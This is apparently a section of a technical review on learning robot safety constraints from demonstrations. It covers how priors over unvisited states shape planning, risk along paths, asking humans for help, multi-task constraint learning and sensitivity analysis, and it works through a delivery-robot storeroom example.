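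But the network has to detect unfamiliar trajectories, and its training doesn't guarantee that it will. If it wrongly assigns 20 favourable counts to a trip through the storeroom, the trip scores 0.90 at 90% confidence, just like a well-supported trip. Requiring a higher confidence level would lower both scores without showing which was wrong.

The paper's experiments measured how often the learned policies broke the true constraint. At 70% confidence, this violation rate fell below 30% in four of five simulated robot tasks, all but the pendulum. For a walking robot with 150 demonstrations, raising the confidence from 30% to 90% reduced both violations and reward. At 80% confidence, the violation rate eventually fell below 20% with 100, 200 or 300 demonstrations, and more demonstrations led to higher rewards.

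These results show that the confidence level can control how cautious a policy is, but they don't show whether the network's scores are accurate for states the policy avoids. A policy that stays on familiar routes can have a low violation rate even if the network's score for the storeroom is badly wrong. Checking that score would require evidence about the storeroom itself or about rooms known to follow the same rule. Demonstrations of other tasks might provide that evidence.

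## How a planner acts on prior beliefs about unseen states

The delivery robot has to choose a route to the east wing even if nobody can check its belief about the storeroom. A planner also needs a rule for turning probabilities into decisions, so two robots that both give the storeroom a 5% chance of being forbidden may still choose different routes if their rules differ.

### Three decision rules

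Suppose the route through the storeroom takes 10 minutes and the way round takes 14, so the shortcut saves 4 minutes. The penalty for entering a forbidden room is equivalent to 100 minutes. Under an expected-penalty rule, the robot multiplies the probability of a violation by this penalty and compares the result with the time saved. The two are equal at a prior of 0.04, where the decision changes. With a prior of 0.03, the expected penalty is 3 minutes, so the robot takes the shortcut. With a prior of 0.05, it is 5 minutes, so the robot goes round.

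A chance constraint sets an upper limit on the probability of a violation, and the planner takes the best route within that limit. Under the strictest rule, the planner avoids any state with a nonzero probability of being forbidden.

| Prior that the storeroom is forbidden | Expected penalty | Risk of at most 10% | Risk of at most 1% | Avoid everything possibly forbidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Through | Through | Through | Through |
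| 0.005 | Through | Through | Through | Round |
| 0.03 | Through | Through | Round | Round |
| 0.05 | Round | Through | Round | Round |
| 0.20 | Round | Round | Round | Round |

A planner given only the MAP label would go through in every row, because "allowed" is always the more probable label.

The expected-penalty rule needs a numerical penalty for violations, which fits badly with the idea of a constraint. If the robot must stay out whatever the reward, the penalty is in effect infinite, and any prior probability above zero closes the shortcut. With a finite penalty, the size the modeller chooses matters as much as the prior. Doubling it from 100 to 200 would halve the break-even probability from 0.04 to 0.02, so the robot would stay out at a probability of 0.03. A chance constraint limits the probability of a violation and needs no penalty, but it doesn't account for the stakes. A 1%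 limit would close the storeroom even if the shortcut saved an hour.

Under the strictest rule, the prior matters only through which possibilities it gives a probability of exactly zero. A prior that allows only one forbidden interval can guarantee that some unvisited floor is safe. An independent prior or a Gaussian process leaves every unvisited state with some chance of being forbidden, so the robot could go only where demonstrators had been. *Uncertainty-Aware Constraint Learning for Adaptive Safe Motion Planning from Demonstrations* points out that the guaranteed-safe area can be tiny or split into disconnected pieces, in which case there may be no route.

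### Risk along a whole path

Most routes through areas no demonstrator visited cross more than one unseen state. If a corridor has 20 unseen cells, each with a 0.05 chance of being forbidden, the probability that the whole corridor is open depends on how the prior links the cells.

| Prior over the 20 cells | Chance that a given cell is forbidden | Chance that the whole path is safe | Expected number of forbidden cells |
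|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly one is forbidden | 0.05 | 0 | 1 |
| Independent | 0.05 | 0.36 | 1 |
| Four blocks of five, each block all forbidden or all allowed | 0.05 | 0.81 | 1 |
| All 20 forbidden or all 20 allowed | 0.05 | 0.95 | 1 |

A planner that allows a 10% risk would use the corridor only under the prior in the bottom row. But a planner that commits to the whole path and incurs a penalty of 100 for each forbidden cell it enters would make the same choice under all four priors, because the expected penalty is 100 under each.

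Under an expected-penalty rule, the priors do give different results if the robot can detect a violation and turn back. It then incurs the penalty at most once, so the expected penalty is 64 if the cells are independent and 5 if they all share the same status. In the second case, one step into the corridor reveals the status of the other 19 cells.

*Semantic-Metric Bayesian Risk Fields* describes a system that gives a planner a risk estimate for each point in a scene. This map doesn't specify how the risks are correlated, so the planner has to make an assumption about that. Multiplying the safety probabilities treats the points as independent, as do the neural-network methods that multiply step scores. Using only the riskiest point assumes the risks rise and fall together. Adding up the risks gives an upper bound that holds for any correlation, but for this corridor of 20 cells, each with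 a risk of 0.05, the bound is 20 × 0.05 = 1, which guarantees nothing. Guaranteeing 90% safety this way would require an average risk of at most 0.005 per cell.

### Checking the joint probability

Chou and colleagues' Gaussian-process planner uses the correlations directly. It is a version of a rapidly exploring random tree, an algorithm that grows a branching set of paths from the starting state. In each round, it picks a random target, finds the nearest state in the tree and steers from there towards the target, obeying the vehicle's dynamics.

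Before adding a new state, the planner computes the probability that the whole path from the start to that state is safe. If the path has K states, the GP gives a joint normal distribution for the K values of the constraint function g. The planner integrates this distribution over the region where all K values are at most zero, and keeps the new state only if the resulting probability meets the required level.

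Extending a path can only lower the probability that the whole path is safe, so a risky stretch near the start leaves less room for risk later. A path is also no more likely to be safe than its riskiest state. Under a prior mean of zero, a planner that requires a 90% probability of safety will therefore never go far from the data, even if doing so would save a lot of time.

With a lower prior mean, the length scale can determine whether a route meets the 90% requirement. For example, a planner might face a 10-metre corridor far from any data, with a squared-exponential kernel and a prior that gives each point a 5% chance of being forbidden. If the length scale is 2 metres, the corridor has at most an 86% chance of being open and fails the requirement. If it is 10 metres, the chance is at least 90.9% and the corridor passes.

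Chou and colleagues show five plans for the simulated car made with the 90% requirement, and all five satisfied the true constraint. This is weak evidence that the probabilities are accurate, because five independent plans that each had a 10% chance of failing would all succeed 59% of the time. Planning took three minutes on average, about half of which was spent calculating the joint probabilities.

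### Replanning after new observations

A robot that can sense constraints as it moves can change its plan along the way. Chou, Ozay and Berenson plan with the truncated belief described earlier, which keeps the prior weight of every shape that is consistent with the demonstrations. The robot follows its plan until a sensor shows that the plan is unsafe or no longer the best. It then removes the shapes that the new observation contradicts and plans again. If the possible observations are few enough, the method can compute the alternative plans in advance.

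One version chooses the plan most likely to be safe. Another minimises the plan's cost divided by its probability of being safe. In the storeroom example, this ratio favours the 10-minute shortcut for any prior below about 0.29, whereas the expected-penalty rule favours it only below 0.04. The ratio makes sense if a failed attempt loses only time and the robot can try again. It would be a poor rule for a room where one mistake carries a penalty of 100.

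In the test with a payload of unknown weight, the quadrotor had too little time to reach the goal on a path that satisfied every possible constraint. In the first plan, it flew over all the possible obstacles and risked exceeding the unknown limit on the motors. This plan was safe under 69% of the possible constraints, and backup plans covered the cases where it failed.

The table compares this with two alternatives. The sampling planner draws possible constraints one at a time and looks for a path that satisfies all those drawn so far, stopping when no such path exists. The optimistic planner avoids only the states known to be unsafe and a small buffer around them.

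| Planner | Average violations | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Belief with replanning | 0.54 | 0.94 |
| Sampling | 1.30 | 1.36 |
| Optimistic | 9.10 | 4.65 |

The planner's probabilities for its first plan and its backups imply an average of 0.53 violations, almost exactly what the simulations produced. But the true constraints in the test were drawn at random from the planner's belief, so its prior was correct by construction. The result shows that the calculation works, but not what happens when the prior is wrong.

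In a second simulation, the quadrotor crossed a maze with a sensor that could see 2 metres ahead. Five demonstrations had revealed five obstacles but little about their size. The replanning method had an average cost of 1.28. A planner that used only guaranteed-safe states never had to change its route, but it took a long detour with a cost of 6.29. An optimistic planner averaged 5.51 because it kept exploring what was probably a dead end.

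The replanning quadrotor could safely try uncertain passages because it also had to see any doubtful state before reaching it and have room to brake. If it guessed wrong, it took a detour instead of crashing.

In the third test, a robot arm had to move from below a shelf to above it. With two demonstrations and a box-shaped model of the obstacle, the arm reached the goal with 8.19 radians of total joint movement. Without either, it needed several more collisions to locate the shelf, and the total was 18.24 radians. With the optimistic planner, the total was 143.31 radians.

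The optimistic planner also had no demonstrations, so something else must explain most of its extra cost. After each collision, it removed only the movement that had just failed, then tried similar movements that hit the same shelf. In effect, it treated the movements as independent. The other planners used a collision as evidence about the space around it, which let them rule out many movements at once. This was a single task, so the difference might be larger or smaller on others.

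Learning from a collision can also be slow. The arm's sensors showed only that some point on its outer part had touched something, and updating the belief with 300 candidate points took 30 minutes. For the quadrotor, updating the belief with a laser scan of 30,000 points took 1.4 seconds, because the scan showed directly which points were free.

### Exploration the expert never showed

Sometimes the safest plan is to gather information first, but demonstrations may not show this. A courier who already knows which doors are locked never stops to read the signs. A robot learning from the courier doesn't know which doors are locked, so it should read the signs, even though no recording shows anyone doing so. An imitation gap arises when the expert can observe something that the imitator can't. Vuorio, Fellows and colleagues (2024) study this problem for rewards in *A Bayesian Solution To The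 Imitation Gap*.

The main example has two doors, one with treasure behind it (a reward of 10) and one with a tiger (a reward of −100). The expert knows which is which and always opens the door with the treasure. An imitator that doesn't know the expert has this information sees it open each door half the time and concludes that the choice is random. Copying this gives an average return of −45γ, where γ is a discount factor slightly below 1. If listening at the doors has a reward of −1 and always reveals where the tiger is, an agent that listens first gets a return of 10γ − 1. With γ = 0.99, the two returns are about −45 and 9.

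An expert who knows the answer has no reason to listen, so the fact that it doesn't listen is not evidence that listening is bad. The learner therefore has to rely on its prior for the listening states. A learner that wrongly assumed the expert was uncertain would expect it to visit these states, and would mistake their absence from the demonstrations for evidence that listening is bad.

Vuorio and colleagues' method first infers a posterior over rewards from the demonstrations and rescales the rewards to a known range. It then replaces the rewards of chosen exploration states with a prior, setting each to k times the maximum reward, where k can be uncertain. Finally, it trains a policy that weighs the assumed loss of reward from exploring against the value of what the agent might learn.

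In the experiments, each listen was correct 85% of the time. After one listen, opening the indicated door still has an expected reward of −6.5, because the penalty for finding the tiger is so large. After two listens that agree, the expected reward is 6.7. The table shows how the best stopping rule depends on the assumed listening cost, ignoring discounting.

| Assumed cost of one listen | k | Lead in favour of one door before opening it | Chance of finding the treasure |
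|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −0.01 | 4 | 99.9% |
| 1 | −0.1 | 3 | 99.5% |
| 5 | −0.5 | 2 | 97% |
| 20 | −2 | 1 | 85% |
| 50 | −5 | 0 | 50% |

The demonstrations are the same in every row. In the bottom row, the agent expects such a large penalty for listening that it picks a door at random, as the naive imitator does.

The experiments showed the same pattern. As the average k rose towards 1, the agent listened more and found the treasure more often, but at exactly 1 it listened forever and never opened a door. In a larger maze with image observations, middle values led to about as much exploration as a hand-written reward. An agent without the exploration prior initially chose a door at random.

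The method leaves part of the problem to the designer, who has to list the states where exploration is acceptable. In the tests, Vuorio and colleagues knew these states in advance. A delivery robot would need to know that reading a sign is harmless before it could use the sign to find out whether entering the storeroom is also harmless.

### Forbidden or allowed by default

Many systems use a fixed default for unseen states instead of a probability. Under the expected-penalty rule, treating an unseen state as allowed is right if its probability of being forbidden is below the gain from entering divided by the penalty for a violation. This threshold can change from trip to trip, so the right default for the same storeroom can change too.

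| Situation | Gain from entering | Cost of a violation | Enter if the prior is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| A mistake leads to a complaint | 4 | 10 | 0.40 |
| The original example | 4 | 100 | 0.04 |
| A mistake ruins a long experiment | 4 | 10,000 | 0.0004 |
| The original room, with an urgent medical delivery | 60 | 100 | 0.60 |

If the robot can recover from a mistake and remember what it found, trying the storeroom once also helps on later trips. With a prior of 0.05 that the room is forbidden, entering has an expected value of −1 on the first trip. But if the room is allowed, which has a 95% chance, the robot gains another 4 on every later trip. A single later trip therefore adds 3.8 on average, which more than makes up for the expected loss on the first. A robot that presumes the room is forbidden would take the detour every day and never learn whether it was allowed in.

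This argument fails if the first violation destroys the robot or injures someone. Small risks also add up. A robot that enters 50 unrelated rooms, each with a prior probability of 0.03 of being forbidden, has a 78% chance of entering at least one forbidden room, although each decision looked worthwhile. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2024) similarly distinguishes the average chance of catastrophe from the total. If the chance of catastrophe on trip t is 0.01/√t, the average over 10,000 trips is only 0.02%, but the expected number of catastrophes is about two. The paper's algorithm guarantees, with high probability, that the agent avoids catastrophe altogether, but the agent must be able to ask for help.

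The default is often unimportant if the robot can ask a human whether the storeroom is allowed. With a prior of 0.05, asking is better than going around if the answer takes less than 3.8 minutes. With a prior of 0.03, asking is better than going straight in if the answer takes less than 2.9 minutes. With a prior of 0.001, the answer would have to take less than 6 seconds, so the robot should usually enter without asking.

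A robot that asked about every state would be useless, so it has to generalise from the answers it gets. In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) let an agent consult a mentor and transfer what it learns between similar states. They prove that both the number of questions and the reward lost relative to the mentor grow more slowly than the number of steps, even if some mistakes are permanent. The similarity assumption lets the agent generalise in much the same way as correlations in a prior would. If two storerooms look alike but only one contains exposed wiring, an answer about the safe one could mislead the agent about the other.

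Help can also come after a mistake. Xie, Tajwar and colleagues (2022), in *When to Ask for Help*, train agents to detect and avoid states they can't leave unaided, and to ask for help if they enter one. For example, a robot arm that pushes an object off a table can't get it back, but a person can pick it up. In simulated control tasks, the method needed less experience and fewer interventions than existing methods. If a person really can undo the damage, a planner can reasonably presume that more states are allowed.

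Assuming that unseen states are forbidden has drawbacks even where caution is justified. In *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints*, SafeQIL's average reward was negative on two tasks, where the human demonstrators earned 14.1 and 7.5 without breaking a constraint. Refusing to enter unfamiliar states also assumes that the robot has somewhere safe to wait. A delivery robot can stop in a corridor, but a quadrotor with a low battery has to land somewhere.

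Presuming that unseen states are forbidden therefore works best where harm would be permanent and the robot can wait safely or ask someone. Presuming them allowed is better suited to places where the robot can see a hazard in time to stop, or can easily recover from a mistake. If harm is permanent, delay has serious consequences and nobody can answer, neither presumption is safe. The robot then has to rely on the exact value of the prior. In the example of the ruined experiment, whether it should enter depends on whether that value is 0.0001 or 0.001.

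## Learning the prior and gathering evidence that replaces it

When a decision depends on whether a prior is 0.0001 or 0.001, a modeller's guess is unlikely to be good enough. If the robot knows the status of other rooms, it can estimate the prior from them. It can also make the prior matter less by collecting demonstrations of other tasks, simulating what the demonstrators might have done, or asking them.

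### Learning how common constraints are

If the sparsity level ρ (the density of forbidden states) is fixed, learning about one room never changes the belief about another. A hierarchical prior treats ρ as unknown and gives it a prior of its own. Learning the status of any room then changes the robot's estimate of ρ, and therefore its belief about every room it hasn't seen.

Modellers often give ρ a Beta distribution because the arithmetic is simple. If the prior is Beta(a, b), and the robot knows that f states are forbidden and n are allowed, an unseen state is forbidden with probability

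(a + f) / (a + b + f + n)

A Beta(1, 1) prior makes every density of forbidden states from 0 to 1 equally likely. With 40 states known to be allowed and none known to be forbidden, an unseen state has a 1/42 (2.4%) chance of being forbidden. If the robot then learns that 8 other states are forbidden, the chance rises to 9/50 (18%).

| Prior on the density | Before any evidence | After 40 allowed | After 8 more, all forbidden |
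|---|---|---|---|
| Beta(1, 1) | 50% | 2.4% | 18% |
| Beta(1, 19) | 5% | 1.7% | 13% |
| Beta(50, 950) | 5% | 4.8% | 5.5% |

The parameters a and b act like counts of forbidden and allowed states seen in advance. In the bottom row, the 1,000 imaginary observations far outweigh the 48 real ones, so the prior behaves almost like a fixed density of 5%. The modeller still has to choose a and b, but if they are small, real observations soon outweigh them.

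An unknown density ρ also makes the states along a path correlated. Before any evidence, a Beta(1, 1) prior on ρ gives a corridor of ten unseen states a 9% chance of being open, compared with 0.1% if each state had an independent 50% chance of being allowed. The chance is higher under the Beta prior because ρ may be low, in which case all ten states are probably allowed.

### Whether demonstrated states are a fair sample

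These calculations assume that the states were picked without regard to whether they are allowed, as when an inspector chooses rooms at random. But couriers enter only allowed rooms, so 40 visited rooms would all be allowed even in a building where most rooms were forbidden.

Suppose couriers left each of 40 parcels in a different group of ten equally convenient rooms, picking at random from the allowed ones. Each visit then shows only that at least one room in that group was allowed, which has probability 1 − ρ^10 instead of 1 − ρ, where ρ is the probability that a room is forbidden. With a Beta(1, 1) prior on ρ, a robot that accounts for this would expect 33% of the rooms elsewhere to be forbidden, compared with 2.4% if it treated the 40 rooms as a random sample.

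The simple count is right when the 40 states lie along the only sensible route, because the couriers would have made a visible detour if any of them had been forbidden. The probability that the whole route is open is (1 − ρ)^40, the same as for 40 states drawn at random.

Forbidden states are harder to count, because the robot can recognise them only where couriers would otherwise have gone. A learner can handle both problems by inferring ρ and the constraints together from the full likelihood, which accounts for the visit probabilities. It must still assume that the density near the recorded routes also holds elsewhere, which may be badly wrong for plant rooms and chemical stores.

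### How people judge untried options

A modeller can relax that assumption by giving each part of the building its own density. Gershman and Niv (2015), in *Novelty and Inductive Generalization in Human Reinforcement Learning*, tested whether people learn separate averages like this for rewards. In their model, each environment has an average success rate b, and the options within it have success rates that cluster around b. If someone has tried an option C times and succeeded R times, the estimated success rate for a given b is

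(R + qb) / (C + q)

where q describes how similar the options are. For an untried option, the estimate is simply b. With q = 5 and b = 0.75, one failure lowers the estimate from 75% to 62.5%. Since b is unknown, the model averages over its possible values, weighted by experience with all the options in that environment.

In the first experiment, 14 students played a farming game set on six planets. In each of 60 trials per planet, they saw a crop, rated how likely it was to pay off, and then saw whether it did. The more often earlier crops on a planet had paid off, the higher the students rated a crop they had never seen there. On planets left out of the fitting, the hierarchical model predicted their ratings better than a model that gave every new crop the same starting value (p < 0.005). The students also distinguished between crops, choosing the better of two 68% of the time.

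In the second experiment, 15 students chose between a crop that changed occasionally and a reference crop that paid off half the time. They played 100 trials on each of 12 planets. On half the planets, every new crop paid off 75% of the time, and on the others, every new crop paid off 25% of the time. Students were again more willing to try a new crop where earlier ones had done well, but they were optimistic about new crops in general. Even where earlier crops had paid off only 20% of the time, students chose a new one over the reference crop more than 40% of the time.

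The experiments concerned rewards, and participants lost little when a crop failed, so people may be less optimistic about entering rooms that could be forbidden. Gershman and Niv had also told participants in the first experiment that planets differed in fertility. Because the experimenters chose which crops appeared, participants didn't face the sampling problem that a robot watching couriers faces.

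### Demonstrations of several tasks

A learned density gives every unseen room in a group the same probability. To learn about a particular room, the robot needs evidence specific to it, which other errands may provide. Suppose the robot records ten deliveries in the east wing, where each courier would cut through the storeroom with probability 0.3 if it were allowed. If it is allowed, there is a 97% chance that at least one courier goes through, and the robot then knows that the storeroom is allowed. If no courier does, the probability that the storeroom is forbidden rises from 5% to 65%.

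This works if the same constraint applies to every task. Chou and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that has to avoid the scene of an accident wherever it is going. A demonstrator with goals in different places passes different states, so fewer states are left without evidence.

Kim, Swamy and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations*, extend the single-task training loop to K tasks with known rewards. Their objective is

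max over c, min over π₁ … π_K, max over λ₁ … λ_K ≥ 0 of the sum over k of

J(π_k^E, r_k − λ_k c) − J(π_k, r_k − λ_k c)

J(π, f) is the expected total of f over a trip by an agent following policy π. For task k, r_k is the reward, π_k^E is the demonstrator's policy and π_k is the learner's. The function c assigns a constraint cost to each state and action, and λ_k is the weight on that cost in task k. The learner looks for policies that earn a high reward without incurring more constraint cost than the demonstrators. The search over c is for a cost that separates the learner's trips from the demonstrators'.

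All the tasks share the same c, so forbidding a state that one demonstrator visited would raise that demonstrator's cost, even if the others never went there. The algorithm alternates between training a policy for each task and updating c on the data from all of them.

Kim and colleagues tested this with a simulated four-legged robot in a maze. The robot could walk through the walls, but each step inside one broke the constraint. The maze had ten goals along its right-hand side, each with two possible starting positions. A network trained on one goal learned false walls that would have blocked more than half of the tasks. Averaging the outputs of ten separately trained networks also failed, as did taking their maximum. A single network trained on all ten goals approximately recovered the maze, and the resulting policies matched the demonstrators' reward and safety. The experiment used the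 same goals for training and testing, so it doesn't show how well the learned walls would work for a new goal.

Identifying the constraint completely is much harder. Kim and colleagues' condition for doing so requires as many independent demonstrator policies as there are state-action pairs, all of them optimal and all held back by the constraint. A 10 × 10 grid with four actions would need 400 policies. They also prove a weaker guarantee that, with enough recorded tasks, the learner is nearly as safe as the demonstrators on average, if future tasks come from the same distribution. Halving the permitted error takes about four times as many tasks. The guarantee doesn't cover an errand to a part of the building where the recorded errands never went.

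Later studies have used more tasks but still found errors in the learned constraints. Qadri and colleagues applied the method to a simulated car with about 200 pairs of start and goal positions, and attributed the remaining errors to places with few demonstrations. Adding tasks took a lot of computation because each one needed its own reinforcement-learning run. The researchers also suggest combining constraints learned from different vehicles and keeping only the states forbidden for all of them, because each learned constraint depends on the vehicle.

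Yang and Sibai trained a safety filter using a variation of Kim and colleagues' method (*Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning*, 2025). The filter changes a controller's planned action as little as possible while keeping the system in states it classifies as safe. The table compares this filter with one trained on the true safety labels and with an earlier method that treats the edge of the demonstrated region as unsafe. Each entry gives the collision rate, then the success rate, in per cent.

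| Simulated system | Edge treated as unsafe | Learned constraint | True labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point robot | 0 / 9.8 | 0 / 80.6 | 0 / 86.2 |
| Pendulum | 5.0 / 95.0 | 0.2 / 99.8 | 0.6 / 99.4 |
| Car | 69.3 / 6.4 | 1.8 / 97.6 | 0.3 / 99.6 |
| Quadrotor | 75.0 / 0 | 17.1 / 77.2 | 1.5 / 98.0 |

The learned constraint did almost as well as the true labels except on the quadrotor. A slower version of the training reduced the quadrotor's collision rate to 9.3%.

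Having many goals doesn't guarantee good coverage. The point robot's 150 demonstrations, for example, had different starts and goals, but each goal lay roughly opposite its start, so the paths passed close to the obstacle in the middle. The learned constraint covered the obstacle correctly, but it also forbade the area farther out, where there were few demonstrations.

### Simulated detours

When more demonstrations are hard to collect, a learner can simulate behaviour that the demonstrators avoided. Zhang and colleagues call their version of this Counterfactual KKT (CF-KKT). It works in four steps:

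1. Train a network on the demonstrations to predict the next state from the current state and action.
2. Take 24 consecutive steps from a demonstration and make 64 copies with random changes to the actions.
3. Predict where each copy leads and estimate its total reward, including the reward likely to follow the last step.
4. Keep the copies that score higher than the demonstrator's own actions, and train a constraint network to give their states high scores, meaning forbidden.

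If the demonstrator is optimal and the estimates are exact, every sequence the method keeps must break a constraint. The estimates are approximate, but in five simulated robot tasks, at least 92% of the sequences the method kept broke the true constraint. Some did so only after several steps. In the task where a running robot had to stay in front of a line, none of the kept sequences broke the constraint on the first step, but 83% were breaking it on the last.

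Zhang and colleagues mainly compared CF-KKT with ICSDICE, an offline method, which learns from a fixed data set without further exploration. ICSDICE received the same safe demonstrations as CF-KKT, plus trajectories that could include violations. In four mazes, they measured the overlap between the learned and true forbidden regions, which is the area in both divided by the area in either. CF-KKT averaged 0.707 and ICSDICE 0.425. To make the scores comparable, they marked the top-scoring 15% of positions as forbidden for every method, so the test measured how well each method ranked positions, but not whether it could work out how much of the maze was forbidden.

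On the robot tasks, CF-KKT reduced constraint violations by 34.6% to 96.8%. The table gives the average number of steps per episode that violated the constraint, where an episode lasts up to 1,000 steps.

| Robot and constraint | ICSDICE | CF-KKT |
|---|---|---|
| Four-legged robot, speed limit | 87.5 | 2.8 |
| Four-legged robot, limit on joint speeds | 82.3 | 15.3 |
| Hopping robot, limit on foot angle | 110.6 | 17.6 |
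| Running robot, forbidden area behind a line | 83.0 | 54.3 |
| Walking robot, speed limit | 170.1 | 74.3 |

CF-KKT learned the constraint from safe demonstrations alone, but the experiment then trained the final policies partly on data that could include violations. A team without such data would need another way to train its policy.

When Zhang and colleagues trained the constraint network on the simulated detours alone, it rejected every transition in the test data, because the detours were all examples of forbidden behaviour. Trained only by applying the KKT conditions to the demonstrations, it accepted too many transitions in four of the five tasks. The share of transitions accepted was wrong by an average of 53 percentage points with the detours alone, 23 with the KKT conditions alone and 12 with both.

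CF-KKT's evidence comes only from near the demonstrations, because every simulated detour starts from a demonstrated state and lasts 24 steps. In the mazes, these detours covered much of the space. A point that starts at rest and accelerates fully in one direction can travel about 1.2 units in 24 steps, and the mazes were only 2 units wide. If a delivery robot's steps were half a metre long, a detour could reach at most 12 metres from the recorded routes, too short to reach the east storeroom 40 metres away.

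Longer detours would not solve the problem, because the learned predictions are least reliable far from the demonstrations. The method also keeps only detours that increase the reward, so it provides no evidence about a room that would not have helped the couriers.

### Choosing which question to ask

The robot can ask the demonstrator about places that neither recordings nor simulations cover. Since people have limited patience, it should ask the most informative questions, and the prior determines which those are.

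In the earlier corridor example, a forbidden stretch starts at 4 metres and ends somewhere between 4 and 8. If all lengths are equally likely, the robot should first ask whether position 6 is forbidden, because either answer rules out half the possibilities. Five questions chosen this way would narrow the location of the end to a 12.5-centimetre interval. Under the prior that favours longer stretches, the best first question is about position 6.8. Under the independent prior, position 7 is the most uncertain, but the answer would reveal nothing about the positions around it.

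The best question also depends on the robot's objective. Suppose the robot is trying to reduce classification errors, a laboratory has a 40% chance of being forbidden, and ten storerooms have a 20% chance each. If the robot classified all of them as allowed, it would make an average of 0.4 errors on the laboratory and 2 on the storerooms. If the rooms are independent, asking about the laboratory removes 0.4 expected errors and asking about one storeroom removes 0.2. If all the storerooms follow the same rule, asking about one removes 2.

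The laboratory is the better choice under both priors when measured by entropy, which is how unpredictable an answer is. Its answer has an entropy of 0.97 bits, compared with 0.72 bits for a storeroom's. Entropy doesn't account for how many rooms the robot would otherwise misclassify.

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Nonparametric Spatio-Temporal Subgoal Modeling (2018)* describes a method that learns a demonstrator's subgoals. It uses entropy in a similar way, selecting a state for the next demonstration where its predictions of the demonstrator's behavior are most uncertain. This required fewer demonstrations than selecting states at random.

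The method in *Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* finds high-variance boundary points by drawing several possible constraint functions from its Gaussian-process posterior and searching the boundary of each. It then chooses a start and a goal so that an efficient path between them would probably touch the true boundary near one of these points. The demonstrator can therefore provide the missing evidence without breaking the constraint.

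The length scale strongly affects which demonstrations the method requests. Ignoring gradients, a GP with a length scale of 1 metre still has 99.99% of its prior variance 3 metres from a single known boundary point. With a length scale of 6 metres, only 22% remains. A demonstration at that distance would appear very informative under the shorter length scale, but under the longer one the method would probably request a demonstration elsewhere.

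A question can't look informative if the prior has already ruled out one of the answers. For example, a robot whose prior allows only one forbidden stretch in the corridor will never ask about position 9.

### Repeating the inference under other priors

To find beliefs that depend on the prior, a modeller can run a sensitivity analysis, which repeats the inference under several plausible priors and reports the states whose classification changes. In the table, the robot treats a room as off limits if the probability that it is forbidden is above 10%. The last prior assumes that the two storerooms usually follow the same rule and that 20 couriers have avoided the west one.

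| Room and evidence | Prior 1% | Prior 5% | Prior 20% | Prior 5%, storerooms linked | Does the label change? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy room, visited | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | No, always allowed |
| Atrium, visit probability 0.7, avoided by 3 couriers | 27% | 66% | 90% | 66% | No, always off limits |
| Side room, visit probability 0.1, avoided by 20 couriers | 8% | 30% | 67% | 30% | Yes |
| East storeroom, no direct evidence | 1% | 5% | 20% | 59% | Yes |

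The atrium keeps its label even though its probability changes a great deal, because all four values are above the limit. With a limit of 50%, its label would change too. A question or another demonstration would be most useful for the side room and the storeroom, because the robot's decision about them currently depends on which prior the modeller picked.

The same approach works for other assumptions. Yang and Sibai varied the score above which their method labels a state unsafe, and found that a poor choice could noticeably reduce performance. They recommend choosing it with validation data, but a robot has no such data for a wing that nobody recorded. Zhang and colleagues find that, under certain regularity conditions, small errors in the learned dynamics change the recovered constraint's parameters roughly in proportion.

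The algorithm can matter too. In one of Zhang and colleagues' tests, a four-legged robot had to stay in front of a line at −3. Their method for constraints of a known form placed the line at −2.05, while a version of ICSDICE that assumed the same form placed it at −3.99.

A sensitivity analysis can show disagreements only among the priors the modeller includes. If the table had contained only the three independent priors, the east storeroom's probability would have ranged from 1% to 20%, and nothing would have suggested that it could be as high as 59%.
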